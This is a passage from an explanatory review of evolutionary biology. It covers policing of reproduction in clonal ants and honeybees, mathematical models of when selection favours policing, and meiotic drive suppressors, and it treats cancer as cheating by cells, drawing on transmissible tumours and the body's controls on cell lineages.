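The clonal raider ant, *Cerapachys biroi*, provides a stricter test because its nestmates are genetically nearly identical. Its colonies have no queen, and all workers lay eggs at some point in their lives. The workers stay in the nest and lay in synchrony for about 18 days. When the larvae hatch, the workers stop laying and spend about 16 days raiding other ants' nests for food.

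Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013), in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, watched 11 laboratory colonies for 13 months. Sometimes several ants dragged a nestmate out of the nest, held her down by the legs, and bit and stung her for hours or days, often until she died. Of 201 victims, 92.5% had four to six egg-producing tubes, while most attackers had two. Ants with four to six tubes make up only about 5% of a normal colony. About 85% of the attacks the researchers could date took place during the foraging phase, when no ant should be laying eggs.

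*Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013) argues that active ovaries alone do not provoke nestmates to attack an ant. The victims' ovaries were as active as those of normal ants in the laying phase. A comparison of colonies with and without larvae showed that larvae usually suppress the ants' ovaries, but the victims had evidently failed to respond to this signal. They also had an unusual mixture of chemicals on their bodies, which might be how nestmates recognize them.

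In eight colonies, the victims matched their attackers and other nestmates at every genetic marker the researchers examined. Two more colonies contained two types that differed by a single variant, but neither type was more likely to be attacked. The victims were therefore not members of a foreign parasitic lineage. The researchers estimate that between 0.09% and 0.9% of ants become victims, which is probably too many for new mutations to explain. They suggest that most victims differ in how active their genes are rather than in the genes themselves.

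If so, the victims are not cheaters in the evolutionary sense, because they carry no variant that could spread at their nestmates' expense. Policing here corrects errors in development, which is useful even in a perfect clone if individuals sometimes fail to respond to signals that coordinate the group. In Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows* (2013), Kronauer compared this policing with the way an immune system destroys cancer cells.

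The ants' policing would not necessarily stop a true cheater. Teseo and colleagues point out that a selfish lineage would do better to lay extra eggs during the normal laying phase, when it would not stand out. The attacks would catch only mutants that ignored the larvae and laid at the wrong time.

The benefit to the colony is also inferred. Ants that ignore the larvae can lay more often, so we might expect a colony of them to outgrow one that keeps to the cycle. Since the cycle persists, Teseo and colleagues reason that it must have some advantage that policing protects, but they did not compare the output of colonies with and without policing. They also accept that policing may first have evolved in a sexually reproducing ancestor, when nestmates had conflicting genetic interests.

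Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003), in *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant*, described policing in *Platythyrea punctata*, another ant that reproduces asexually. Later studies found that its colonies are often genetically mixed because unrelated colonies merge, and that policing is more common in the mixed ones. *Policing and dominance behaviour in the parthenogenetic ant Platythyrea punctata* (2009) adds that occasional sex or the adoption of foreign workers could also create genetic differences within colonies. Genetic conflict may therefore explain some of the aggression in this species.

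### Anarchistic honeybees

Policing sometimes fails in honeybees too. In rare "anarchistic" colonies, workers lay many eggs even when a queen is present, and enough of these eggs escape removal that the colony raises many workers' sons.

A worker whose eggs survive gains at the expense of most other workers. If the queen has mated ten times and a worker replaces one of the queen's sons with her own, that worker's relatedness to the male rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The other workers' average relatedness to him falls from 0.25 to about 0.15. The laying worker's full sisters are an exception, because they are related to her sons by 0.375. Workers with the same father could therefore gain from sparing one another's eggs, if they could recognize those eggs.

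Chaline (2004) studied a naturally occurring anarchistic colony in which workers sired by about half of the fathers produced males. This lowered the inclusive fitness of the workers as a whole. Anarchy may stay rare partly because daughters of such colonies also lose some of their offspring when they become queens. In experiments, workers removed eggs laid by anarchistic queens more often than those laid by normal queens.

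Policing can also harm a colony by continuing too long. When a colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, workers normally stop policing and raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. Chaline describes a queenless colony in which policing never stopped. Many workers developed active ovaries and laid eggs, but the colony raised none of the eggs and died without producing any males.

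## When selection favours policing, and when relatedness makes it unnecessary

Among bees and wasps, policing tends to be more effective where workers are less closely related, yet clonal raider ants attack nestmates that are almost genetically identical to them. A simple model of competition for a shared resource explains why low relatedness can favour policing. It assumes that selection has already set the level of selfishness, which is not true of a new cheater in a clone.

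### Competition for a shared resource

Herders who share a pasture can each gain by grazing more animals, but overgrazing reduces what the pasture produces. Suppose an individual puts effort z into competing with the rest of its group, and the group's average effort is Z. Its fitness is

w = (z/Z) × (1 − Z)

The first part is the individual's share of the resource compared with the average member's. The second is the group's output, which falls from 1 when nobody competes to 0 when the average effort reaches 1. Liu, West and Wild built their model of manipulation on the same two parts.

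Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, explains how to find the level at which selfishness settles. If a gene raises its bearer's effort by a small amount x, the group's average rises by rx, because some other members carry the gene too. Here r is relatedness to the whole group, including the individual itself, so it is 0.1 in a group of ten unrelated individuals. The bearer's share grows by (x − rx)/Z, while the group's output falls by rx. When everyone starts at the same level, the gain and the loss balance if

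(1 − r)(1 − Z)/Z = r

which gives Z = 1 − r. The group's output, 1 − Z, is then equal to r.

Gilbert and colleagues found an average relatedness of r = 0.975 in one sample of wild slime-mould fruiting bodies. At that value, a group would lose 2.5% of its output to competition. At r = 0.5 it would lose half, and a group of ten unrelated individuals would lose 90%. The exact figures depend on assuming that output falls linearly with competition, so they are not estimates for real slime moulds.

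### When policing pays

In 1995 Frank added policing to this model. Each individual puts effort a into stopping competition, and the group's average is A. Fitness becomes

w = [A − ca + (1 − A)(z/Z)] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

Policing divides a fraction A of the resource equally and leaves the rest open to competition. It also prevents the same fraction of the damage, so output falls by only (1 − A)Z. The constant c is the fitness an individual loses for each unit of policing it does.

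Suppose nobody polices, selfishness has settled at 1 − r, and a rare mutant puts a small effort δ into policing. Its relatives tend to police too, so the average in its group is rδ. Putting these values into the equation gives

mutant's fitness = r × (1 − cδ) × (1 + (1 − r)δ)

Everyone else has a fitness of r. When δ is small, the mutant does better if

r < 1 − c

The table shows the result when c and δ are both 0.1.

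| Relatedness, r | Fitness without policing | Change in fitness for a rare individual that polices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | +7.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +4.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | About 0 |
| 0.975 | 0.975 | −0.8% |

In this model, selection favours policing least in the most closely related groups. At r = 0.975, policing spreads only if c is below 0.025.

This is surprising, because policing benefits the group but disadvantages the individual, and relatedness usually favours such behaviour. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, explain the result with genetic models of families of full and half siblings. At any given level of competition, selection between groups favours policing more strongly among full siblings. But competition is stronger within less related groups, so policing prevents more damage there. Relatedness discourages policing only because it has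 already reduced selfishness. If selfishness stayed at 0.5 in every group, selection would favour policing when r > c in Frank's equation, and higher relatedness would help it spread.

Brandvain and Wade also found that populations can settle into stable mixtures of individuals that police and individuals that do not. New mutations can then move a population towards the outcome Frank predicts, but this takes on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate. At a rate of one in 100,000, that is around ten billion generations, longer than almost any species lasts.

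Policing can also make individuals more competitive. In Frank's simplest model, once policing starts to spread, it increases until it suppresses all competition. Individuals then compete harder, because competing does not directly harm them and most of their effort has no effect. With r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, average effort rises from 0.5 to about 1.1, which would destroy the group's entire output if policing suddenly stopped. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. If competing directly harms the individual, policing and competition often settle at intermediate levels.

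Small differences in resources can determine who polices. In one of Frank's examples, half of the group has 7.5% more resources than average and the other half has 7.5% less. When c is 0.1, the half with more resources does all the policing.

Low relatedness also favours policing when the benefit comes later. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, models groups in which cooperators give up some fitness to expel selfish members and benefit only in the next round. If cooperating halves an individual's fitness, expulsion can evolve only when relatedness is below 0.5.

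### Changing what policing costs

In Frank's original model, an individual that polices gives up a share of what it would otherwise receive. It therefore loses very little where selfishness is worst, because competition has almost ruined the group. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) removed this assumption in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* and found that selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

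A small change to the equation shows why. If policing costs a fixed amount, cδ, instead of a share, the mutant gains r(1 − r)δ from reduced competition, and policing spreads when

r(1 − r) > c

With c = 0.1, policing evolves only if r is between about 0.11 and 0.89. Below that range, too little of the benefit reaches the individual that polices and its relatives, and above it there is too little selfishness to prevent. A group of ten unrelated individuals has r = 0.1, so it would no longer evolve policing.

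El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing never becomes complete if it cannot recover everything the group loses to selfishness. Policing evolves less easily in large groups and when relatives compete with each other, and selection maintains existing policing more readily than it favours new policing. These results weaken Frank's case for policing among strangers but not his conclusion about close relatives. At r = 0.975, the limit on cost is r(1 − r), or about 0.024, which is almost the same as before.

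### Does policing decline with relatedness?

The insect evidence is mixed, with Wenseleers and Ratnieks reporting different results from Hammond and Keller. Insects also test the commons model only indirectly. Frank treats their policing separately because it shifts reproduction from workers to the queen, so selection for it depends on which males a worker is more closely related to, not on how related the group is overall.

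Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, compared the 26 cantons of Switzerland, each of which runs its own police. He had no data on genetic relatedness, so he used an index of similarity that was lower in cantons with more residents and a higher proportion of foreigners. Cantons with lower scores had more crime per person and spent more per person on police (the correlation between similarity and spending was −0.54 in 2009). This fits the theory but is weak evidence, because the index partly measures how urban a canton is, and cities may have more crime and more police for reasons unrelated to their residents' similarity.

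Clonal raider ants are harder to reconcile with the model, because at r close to 1 almost any cost should prevent policing from evolving. But the ants' attacks may correct errors in development. The commons model leaves out such errors because in it, selection sets every individual's level of selfishness.

### The damage one cheater can do

A new cheating mutation also departs from the level that selection would set. In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) accept that high relatedness reduces the need for enforcement, but argue that some need remains because mutation keeps producing cheaters in clonal groups. They define enforcement as an action that evolves, at least in part, to reduce selfish behaviour among cooperating partners. This includes controls that cells place on themselves, such as genetic links that lower a cheater's fitness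 and backup genes that keep one mutation from disabling cooperation.

A single cheater could ruin its group even when the average conflict in the population is small. Suppose one cell mutates to z = 1 in a group of 1,000 cells that hardly compete, each with z = 0.001. By the first equation, the mutant's share is about 500 times the average. If the group stays at 1,000 cells, and each lineage's share of the next round matches its share of reproduction, the mutant lineage takes over almost at once.

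| Round | Mutant cells | Group's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 2 | About 500 | 50% |
| 3 | About 999 | 0.1% |

If this happens in one group in 1,000, the average loss across all groups is only about 0.1%, but the affected group loses nearly everything. High relatedness across the rest of the genome does not help that group.

Whether a safeguard is worthwhile depends on how often such mutants arise. A safeguard that reduces every group's output by 1% is not worthwhile if the mutants would destroy only one group in 1,000, but it is if groups are so large or long-lived that one in five would be lost. High relatedness helps the safeguard evolve, because nearly all the cells that benefit carry the gene for it. This explains how a clone could evolve strong enforcement even though the commons model predicts little conflict within it.

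Ågren and colleagues modelled six systems, ranging from early replicating molecules to plants and their pollinators. Enforcement evolved in all six over a wide range of conditions, though less readily when it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness. In their model of early multicellular life, they varied the mutation rate and the size of this fitness loss instead of relatedness.

The models show that enforcement can evolve in very different systems, but they are weaker evidence that it is central to cooperation in general. Ågren and colleagues based each model on a specific biological example, and their definition of enforcement covers so many mechanisms that few long-lasting cooperative systems would lack all of them. Their better evidence comes from cases where enforcement fails, such as the Cape honeybee lineage that escapes policing and destroys colonies.

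### Preventing competition instead of punishing it

A group can also prevent its members from gaining by competing, which biologists call repression of competition. If every member receives an equal share whatever it does, z/Z disappears from the first equation and fitness is 1 − Z. Competing then only reduces the group's output, so selfishness falls to zero even when relatedness is low.

The classic example is fair meiosis. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Most animal cells carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm receives one of the two, with an equal chance of either. A gene can therefore normally leave more copies only by helping the whole organism have more offspring. Frank compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose fair rules because they do not know what position they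 will hold in society. The timing of starvation may act as a similar lottery among slime-mould clone-mates.

Prevention can also be less wasteful than punishment. Honeybee workers raise future queens in special cells, so larvae in ordinary cells cannot become queens. Ågren and colleagues contrast this with some stingless bees, whose larvae control their own development. About a fifth of the female larvae become queens, far more than the colony needs, and the workers kill them as soon as they emerge.

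Some genes nevertheless cheat in meiosis. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the *Segregation Distorter* genes kill sperm that carry a sensitive version of the matching chromosome. The chromosome with the killer genes therefore reaches more than half of the offspring, but the male becomes less fertile, which harms genes elsewhere in his genome. In the 1970s the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that selection would favour any of these other genes that suppressed the cheating. Because they far outnumber the cheaters, he compared them to a "parliament of genes" that prevents a few from profiting at the expense of the rest.

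Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled genes that spread by distorting one of their bearer's traits, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. Let t be the distorter's transmission advantage, so that a parent with one copy passes it to a share (1 + t)/2 of its offspring, and let k be the fraction of offspring that the distortion costs the parent. The distorter spreads when

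k < t(1 − k)

A gene that suppresses a distorter spreads when s, the fraction by which the suppressor reduces its bearer's number of offspring, is less than k, the equivalent fraction for the distorter. Suppose a distorter reaches 70% of its bearer's offspring, so that t = 0.4, and reduces the number of offspring by 10%. It spreads because k = 0.1 is less than t(1 − k) = 0.36. A suppressor that reduces the number of offspring by 1% then spreads too, and the distorter disappears. This suppressor would not spread against a distorter that reduced the number by only 0.5%, but that distorter would do little harm.

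Selection on distorters tends to make them stronger, and so more likely to be worth suppressing. Scott and West also simulated conflicts across whole genomes, and the majority generally won regardless of genome size or mutation rate. Their suppressor doesn't reduce fitness when the distorter is absent, so it is less of a burden than a safeguard that every group must maintain all the time.

Suppression occurs in nature and can evolve quickly. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 fruit-fly strains from a natural population and found that suppressors were widespread. In the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina*, bacteria passed from mother to offspring kill males, but Ågren and colleagues report that a gene protecting males can spread within a few generations.

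But the majority does not always win. *Ancient gene drives* (2019) describes drive systems that may have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years. *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* reports that a 1920s survey of another butterfly, *Acraea encedon*, found about 20 females for every male, and that later surveys found the same. A population can survive for decades before a suppressor evolves. An animal with a fast-growing tumour does not have that long, so it depends on controls its ancestors evolved.

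## Cancer as defection by cells of a clonal body

Every tumour descends from cells that once performed normal functions in the body. As an animal grows from a single cell, mutations make its cells genetically different, and lineages that divide more or die less than their neighbours gradually fill more of the tissue.

### How a body's cells come to differ

Cells sometimes make errors when they copy their DNA before dividing. Sunlight and tobacco smoke, for example, can also damage DNA between divisions. *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* reports that single-letter changes per cell per year range from 2.5 in sperm to 51 in the pits of the colon lining, where new cells form. Neurons gain about 17 a year although they no longer divide, so copying errors can't be the only cause.

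Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, analysed cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers and found about 23 mutations per cell per year. At that rate, a cheek cell in a 70-year-old has about 1,600 mutations. Two such cells would differ at one DNA letter in two million, so their relatedness across the genome is almost exactly 1. But if a trillion cells mutated at that rate, and the mutations fell evenly across the genome, nearly 4,000 cells would acquire a mutation at any given letter every year.

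Most mutations have no effect. The few that help a cell lineage expand are called driver mutations, and they need only give it a small advantage. Suppose that a dividing cell leaves either two dividing daughters or none, with equal probability, so that normal lineages stay the same size on average. A mutation that raises the chance of two daughters to 51% makes its lineage grow by an average of 2% per round of division, or about 50-fold over 200 rounds. Even so, 96% of such lineages die out by chance, mostly while they are small.

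Lawson and colleagues looked for this kind of selection by searching for genes with more protein-altering mutations than chance would produce. They found 46 such genes in the lining of the mouth, and about 62,000 driver mutations across all the samples. In older people, 10 to 20% of cheek cells carry at least one driver mutation, mostly in patches less than a millimetre wide.

Mutant lineages can spread much further in the oesophagus. *Commonalities and differences in the mutational signature and somatic driver mutation landscape* describes a study of oesophageal cells from donors who had died of unrelated causes. Each cell had several hundred mutations in donors in their twenties and more than 2,000 in donors in their sixties. Between 12 and 80% of the cells had a mutation in the gene *NOTCH1*, and 2 to 37% had one in *TP53*, which normally helps stop damaged cells from multiplying. *Mutations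 in normal tissues* reports that healthy oesophagus has a tenth as many mutations as healthy skin, yet its cancer-related genes are mutated far more often. The spread of mutant lineages therefore depends on conditions in the tissue as well as on the number of mutations.

Cancer is a rare outcome of cell growth. Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, report that most people have precancerous growths or small tumours in organs such as the prostate, thyroid or breast, and that many of these growths and tumours never become malignant.

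Some expanding lineages may not be a step towards cancer. If a mutation did not affect the risk, it should be about as common in the cells that start tumours as in normal cells. Lawson and colleagues found *NOTCH1* driver mutations in about 10% of cheek cells from people aged 65 to 85, compared with 16% of head and neck tumours. For *TP53*, the figures were 3% and 69%. Taken at face value, this means a cell with a *TP53* mutation is about 70 times as likely to start a tumour as one without it. That is probably an overestimate, because some tumours acquire the mutation after they have started.

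*Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that these mutations impair tumour growth. A *NOTCH1* mutant cell that replaces its neighbours but does the same work resembles a microbe that only divides faster, which does not count as cheating.

### Five forms of cooperation and how they fail

In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) name five kinds of cooperation that keep a body working. They define cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that benefits the cheating cell, and they do not assume that cheating is an evolved strategy. The table gives one of their examples for each kind.

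| Form of cooperation | What healthy cells do | Example of a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained division | Divide only when the tissue needs new cells | Pigment cells multiplied rapidly in growths on 7 of 95 brittle stars, relatives of starfish |
| Controlled death | Die when they are damaged or no longer needed | In a leukaemia-like disease of clams, the cells disable p53, the protein that *TP53* encodes in humans and that can trigger cell death |
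| Division of labour | Specialize in the work of their tissue | Flatworm tumours contain cells that have not specialized |
| Fair use of resources | Share oxygen and nutrients | Many blood vessels grew into muscle tumours in earthworms |
| Care of the surroundings | Clear waste and maintain the protein scaffolding between cells | Human cancer cells dissolve the scaffolding with enzymes and invade nearby tissue |

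Aktipis and colleagues found failures in the division of labour in every form of multicellular life, including plants and fungi. They therefore think faulty specialization may be fundamental to cancer, although the standard list of cancer's "hallmarks" does not include it. But much of their evidence comes from the appearance of growths in old specimens. A mass of unspecialized cells shows that cooperation has failed, but not that the cells benefited from the failure, which the researchers' own definition of cheating requires.

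### Cheaters that die with their victims

Unlike a slime-mould cheater, a tumour usually dies with its host, so the advantages its cells have gained are lost, and the next animal's tumour starts again from normal cells. Selection can improve animals' defences over thousands of generations, but it acts on each tumour for only part of its host's lifetime.

A tumour also endangers eggs or sperm that carry copies of almost all its genes. This doesn't limit the tumour's growth, because the eggs or sperm normally lack the mutations that made its cells multiply.

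A few tumours have outlived the animals in which they began by spreading to others. Weinandt, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Atlantic to Pacific*, count one transmissible cancer in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least ten in bivalves (shellfish such as clams and mussels). Such a cancer must reach a new host and avoid rejection by the host's immune system (*Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms*). Living tumour cells pass between dogs during mating, between devils when they bite each other, and between bivalves through seawater, where the cells can survive for weeks.

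The dog tumour is the oldest known transmissible cancer. *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues, 2019) compared 546 tumours from 43 countries and estimated that they all descend from the cells of one dog that lived 4,000 to 8,500 years ago, probably in Asia. The tumour spread around the world within the last 500 years, probably in dogs that travelled by ship.

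Despite the tumour lineage's long history as a parasite, Baez-Ortega and colleagues found little sign that selection has favoured new driver mutations since several possible ones arose early on. Chance explains most of the later changes. Selection removes harmful mutations only weakly, mostly in essential genes, and a lineage without sex can't reshuffle its genes to produce cells free of them. The tumour may therefore be slowly declining in fitness even though it has spread.

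The dog tumour is not completely cut off from other genomes, however. Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2025) found in *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* that one branch of it took up about 15 million letters of DNA from a host around 2,000 years ago. They found no other transfer of nuclear DNA in the dog tumour and none in the devil tumours, so these events are probably too rare to replace sex.

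The devil tumours are much younger, and Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues (2023) date them to about 1986 and 2011 in *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*. The older tumour evades the immune system by switching off genes for surface molecules that would mark its cells as foreign. The younger one usually keeps these molecules, but its versions may be similar enough to the host's to avoid rejection. Stammnitz and colleagues found plausible signs of selection in both tumours, but for different changes. *Evolution and lineage dynamics of a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* reports that one branch of the older tumour has replaced others at several sites, so this tumour may still be adapting.

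New devil tumours do not always start from a single cell. One tumour contained two lineages, in proportions of about 60% and 40%, and both also occurred separately in other devils. A lineage that exploited other tumour cells could therefore sometimes spread to a new host along with them, whereas a single-cell bottleneck would separate them.

Because these cancers persist, host populations can evolve resistance to a particular tumour. On the Atlantic coast of North America, 1 to 5% of soft-shell clams now carry such a cancer, and it does not progress in about half of those infected. Weinandt and colleagues interpret this as evolved protection, though its mechanism is unknown. The same cancer has reached Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast, where it infected 45% of the clams sampled at one site in 2022 and 81% in 2024.

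### Cooperation among tumour cells

Tumour cells that have stopped cooperating with the body can still benefit one another. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a mouse model of lung cancer in which two types of cell spread to other organs only when both were present. In a breast-cancer model, one lineage needed a growth signal that another released, and the tumour reached its full size only when both lineages were present.

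Not all such help counts as cooperation, because cells may benefit from substances that their neighbours release for other reasons. Capp and colleagues also point out that tumour cells inherit all the genes that healthy cells use to cooperate. A tumour can switch these genes back on, which may explain how complex cooperation appears within a single lifetime even though each tumour has to develop it anew.

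Some cancer cells seem to help their neighbours while dividing more slowly themselves. *Sociobiology meets oncology* (bin Masroni, Koay and colleagues, 2025) describes a minority of breast-cancer cells with high levels of miR-125b, a small RNA molecule. These cells release proteins that help their neighbours survive a chemotherapy drug, but miR-125b also slows their own division. The researchers call this possible altruism but accept other explanations, such as bet hedging, in which a lineage produces several kinds of cell because conditions are unpredictable. If the helpers differ from their neighbours only in gene activity, they resemble the stalk cells of a clonal slime mould.

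Free riders can spread when their difference from producers is inherited. In an experiment that bin Masroni and colleagues describe, researchers grew tumours from a mixture of two modified lineages. One made large amounts of IL-11, a signalling protein that promoted growth of the whole tumour. The other made a different protein and benefited from the IL-11, but did not drive the tumour's growth itself. The free riders multiplied faster and displaced the producers.

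Capp and colleagues note that free riders could in theory drive cooperative tumour cells to extinction. But many tumours grow large and stay well organized, so something must often limit the free riders or keep the burden of helping low enough for cooperative cells to survive alongside them.

### Faulty cells or faulty tissue?

Some biologists reject the idea that cancer begins with selection for selfish cells. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, review the main alternative, the tissue organization field theory of Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto. It holds that cells divide by default and that their surroundings restrain them. On this view, tumours form when communication breaks down between the cells of an organ and the tissue that supports them, with or without mutations.

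If cancer results from selection among mutated cells, some mutations should help lineages expand in normal tissue, and some of these mutations should be much more common in tumours. Tumour cells should also keep growing abnormally when moved into a healthy body. If cancer instead results from disrupted tissue, disrupting the tissue should be enough to cause it, and healthy surroundings should return tumour cells to normal.

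Bertolaso and Dieli cite experiments in which cancer cells began to behave and specialize normally in healthy surroundings despite their genetic defects. This is strong evidence that mutations are not always sufficient to cause cancer, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. Similarly, the slime-mould mutant *chtC* is still a cheater even though it cannot exploit every partner.

The driver mutations in healthy tissue fit parts of both accounts. They show that selection acts among a body's cells long before cancer appears, but also that most cells with these mutations never form a tumour. The excess of *TP53* mutations in tumours and the inherited mutations that raise cancer risk are harder to explain if only the tissue matters. Bertolaso and Dieli accept that hereditary cancers need a genetic explanation, but reply that the genes involved may act through their effects on tissue. That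 is possible, but it makes the two theories harder to tell apart.

Transmissible cancers provide better evidence about whether the fault lies in the cells or in the surrounding tissue. The dog tumour has grown in one host after another for thousands of years, and it is implausible that every host's tissue was already disorganized in the right way. The fault must therefore travel with the cells. The new host still matters, since the disease does not progress in some clams. These few lineages are unusual, so they can't establish how ordinary cancers begin.

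Bertolaso and Dieli also object, more narrowly, that biologists may wrongly assume that selection works in early growths as it does in advanced tumours. The cheek survey has since provided direct evidence of selection in normal tissue, but it also supports part of their point. Several genes that are often mutated in mouth cancers, including *CDKN2A* and *PTEN*, showed little or no sign of selection in healthy cheek cells. Mutations in these genes may help cells only once a tumour has changed its surroundings.

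### Do tumour cells have adaptations?

Philosophers disagree about how much natural selection explains even when it occurs. Pierre-Luc Germain, whose argument Bertolaso and Dieli report, accepts that tumour cells vary, inherit their differences and reproduce at different rates, which is enough for selection. But he argues that selection in tumours rarely produces adaptations in the sense of complex traits built up through many improvements. A cell's success depends heavily on where it happens to be and what nutrients reach it. Many apparent adaptations also arise in a single step. Melanoma cells, for example, can become resistant to the drug vemurafenib by losing part of a gene's product, and tumours acquire a blood supply through signals that healthy tissue already uses.

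Christopher Lean and Anya Plutynski defended an evolutionary explanation of cancer in *The evolution of failure* (2016). Germain and Lucie Laplane replied that selection among whole tumours adds little to our understanding of human cancer.

If tumours build complex adaptations, the longest-lived ones should show a long series of favoured changes. If Germain is right, they should show a few useful changes, often early, and mostly chance changes after that. The dog tumour fits Germain's view better. The devil tumours show more signs of continuing selection, but researchers have not shown that the favoured changes combine into a new complex trait.

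This evidence doesn't settle whether cancer is cheating, because a cell can cheat without a complex adaptation, as slime-mould mutants with one damaged gene do.

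## How animal bodies hold cell lineages in check

Healthy tissue contains many mutant cell lineages that never become tumours, partly because a lineage must get past several controls before it can do much harm. Some work inside the mutant cell, while others depend on the layout of the tissue, the neighbouring cells or the immune system.

### Controls inside the cell

DNA repair acts first, with enzymes that correct mismatched letters in newly copied DNA and cut out letters that sunlight or chemicals have damaged. The enzymes miss some errors. People who inherit a faulty mismatch-repair gene have a much higher risk of colon cancer because their cells mutate faster. Species also differ in how many errors get through. If all mutations arise when cells divide, each division of a colon stem cell adds about 4.4 mutations in mice, 2 in naked mole-rats and 1 in humans, according to *Adult stem cell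 activity in naked mole rats for long-term tissue maintenance*.

When a cell's DNA is badly damaged, the protein p53 builds up. It can pause division while the damage is repaired, stop division permanently (senescence) or trigger the cell's death (apoptosis). Abnormally strong signals to divide also activate p53, so a mutation that makes a cell multiply can also trigger its death. Aktipis and colleagues note that animals have several overlapping checks like this. Cells from people born with one faulty copy of *TP53*, the gene for p53, undergo apoptosis less readily after DNA damage than cells from other people do (*Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*). This control fails when a lineage loses p53 altogether, as many tumours have.

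Most human body cells can also divide only a limited number of times. Telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of their chromosomes, shorten at each division, and after about 50 divisions in the laboratory the cells stop. Fifty doublings could turn one cell into a thousand trillion, more than a human body contains, but the limit still matters because a lineage has usually used up many of its divisions before it turns cancerous, and because many tumour cells die as the tumour grows. Cells without p53 can continue past the limit for a while, but their unprotected chromosomes then fuse and break, which kills most of them. The survivors have usually switched on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, cites a comparison of 15 rodent species in which the larger ones suppressed telomerase more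 strongly.

### Controls outside the cell

Some tissues get rid of mutants without detecting them. The lining of the colon has millions of tiny pits, each with about 2,000 cells. Only a few stem cells at the bottom of each pit divide indefinitely. Their daughter cells move upwards, stop dividing and fall into the gut within about a week, taking any new mutations with them. Aktipis credits John Cairns with the idea that such layouts exist largely to prevent evolution among the body's cells. A mutation can persist if it occurs in a stem cell or stops a daughter cell from leaving. One stem cell's descendants eventually take over each pit by chance, so a mutant lineage can fill a whole pit, but it does not easily spread to the next.

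Cells can also eliminate weaker neighbours, a process called cell competition. Fruit-fly cells with certain mutations that slow protein production can build a whole fly, but they die when they grow beside normal cells. Their death is therefore triggered by the difference between neighbours, not the defect alone. Howe and colleagues describe this as competition without conflict, because a weak cell's death benefits the body and so helps pass on the copies of that cell's genes in the eggs or sperm.

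Cell competition removes weak cells more reliably than selfish ones, because it favours mutants that grow faster than their neighbours. Fly cells with extra Myc, a protein that promotes growth, kill the normal cells around them and take their place. The *NOTCH1* mutants that spread through the human oesophagus also displace normal cells.

The immune system can attack mutant cells that escape the other controls. Most cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and white blood cells called T cells kill cells whose fragments they recognize as foreign. Other immune cells attack cells that display too few fragments. Microbes' recognition systems miss most new cheaters because they compare only a few markers. T cells can detect more of them because the fragments come from thousands of proteins, and a mutation in any of those proteins might appear in a displayed fragment.

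However, T cells cannot detect the many mutations that do not alter a displayed fragment. Tumours also escape by displaying fewer fragments or making surface molecules that switch T cells off. Aktipis and colleagues add that inflammation, which is part of the immune response, often helps tumours grow. People who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant get cancer more often, which suggests that immune attack normally prevents some tumours. But part of the increase comes from cancer-causing viruses, which these patients also struggle to control.

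Species rely on these controls to different degrees. The cells of long-lived bats have only limited internal barriers to excessive division (Simons 2025, *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*), and bats' defences include strong immune systems (Dujon, Biro and colleagues 2025, *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*).

### Separating the germline

Many animals also keep body cells from contributing to the next generation by setting aside a few cells early in development. These cells, the germline, will produce all the eggs or sperm. Setting them aside takes only four rounds of division in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and a few weeks in humans. If experimenters remove these cells from a worm or sea-urchin embryo, the animal develops normally but never makes eggs or sperm.

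In 1987 the biologist Leo Buss argued that early separation of the germline evolved because of conflict among cells. If any cell could become an egg or sperm, selection would favour mutants that did so more often and worked less for the body. Once the germline is separate, a body cell can pass on its genes only by helping the germline cells that share them. Richard Michod later developed this argument with mathematical models. Separation does not stop tumours, but most tumours die with the body.

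In the sea squirt *Botryllus*, which lacks this separation, stem cells travel in the blood and can form either body tissue or eggs and sperm. Neighbouring colonies sometimes fuse, and some strains then stop building the shared body and survive only in the blood and the reproductive organs. But these parasites exploit a different clone rather than their own. Apart from cancers, Howe and colleagues found few examples of cells cheating in complex organisms, and most of those came from species whose individuals fuse.

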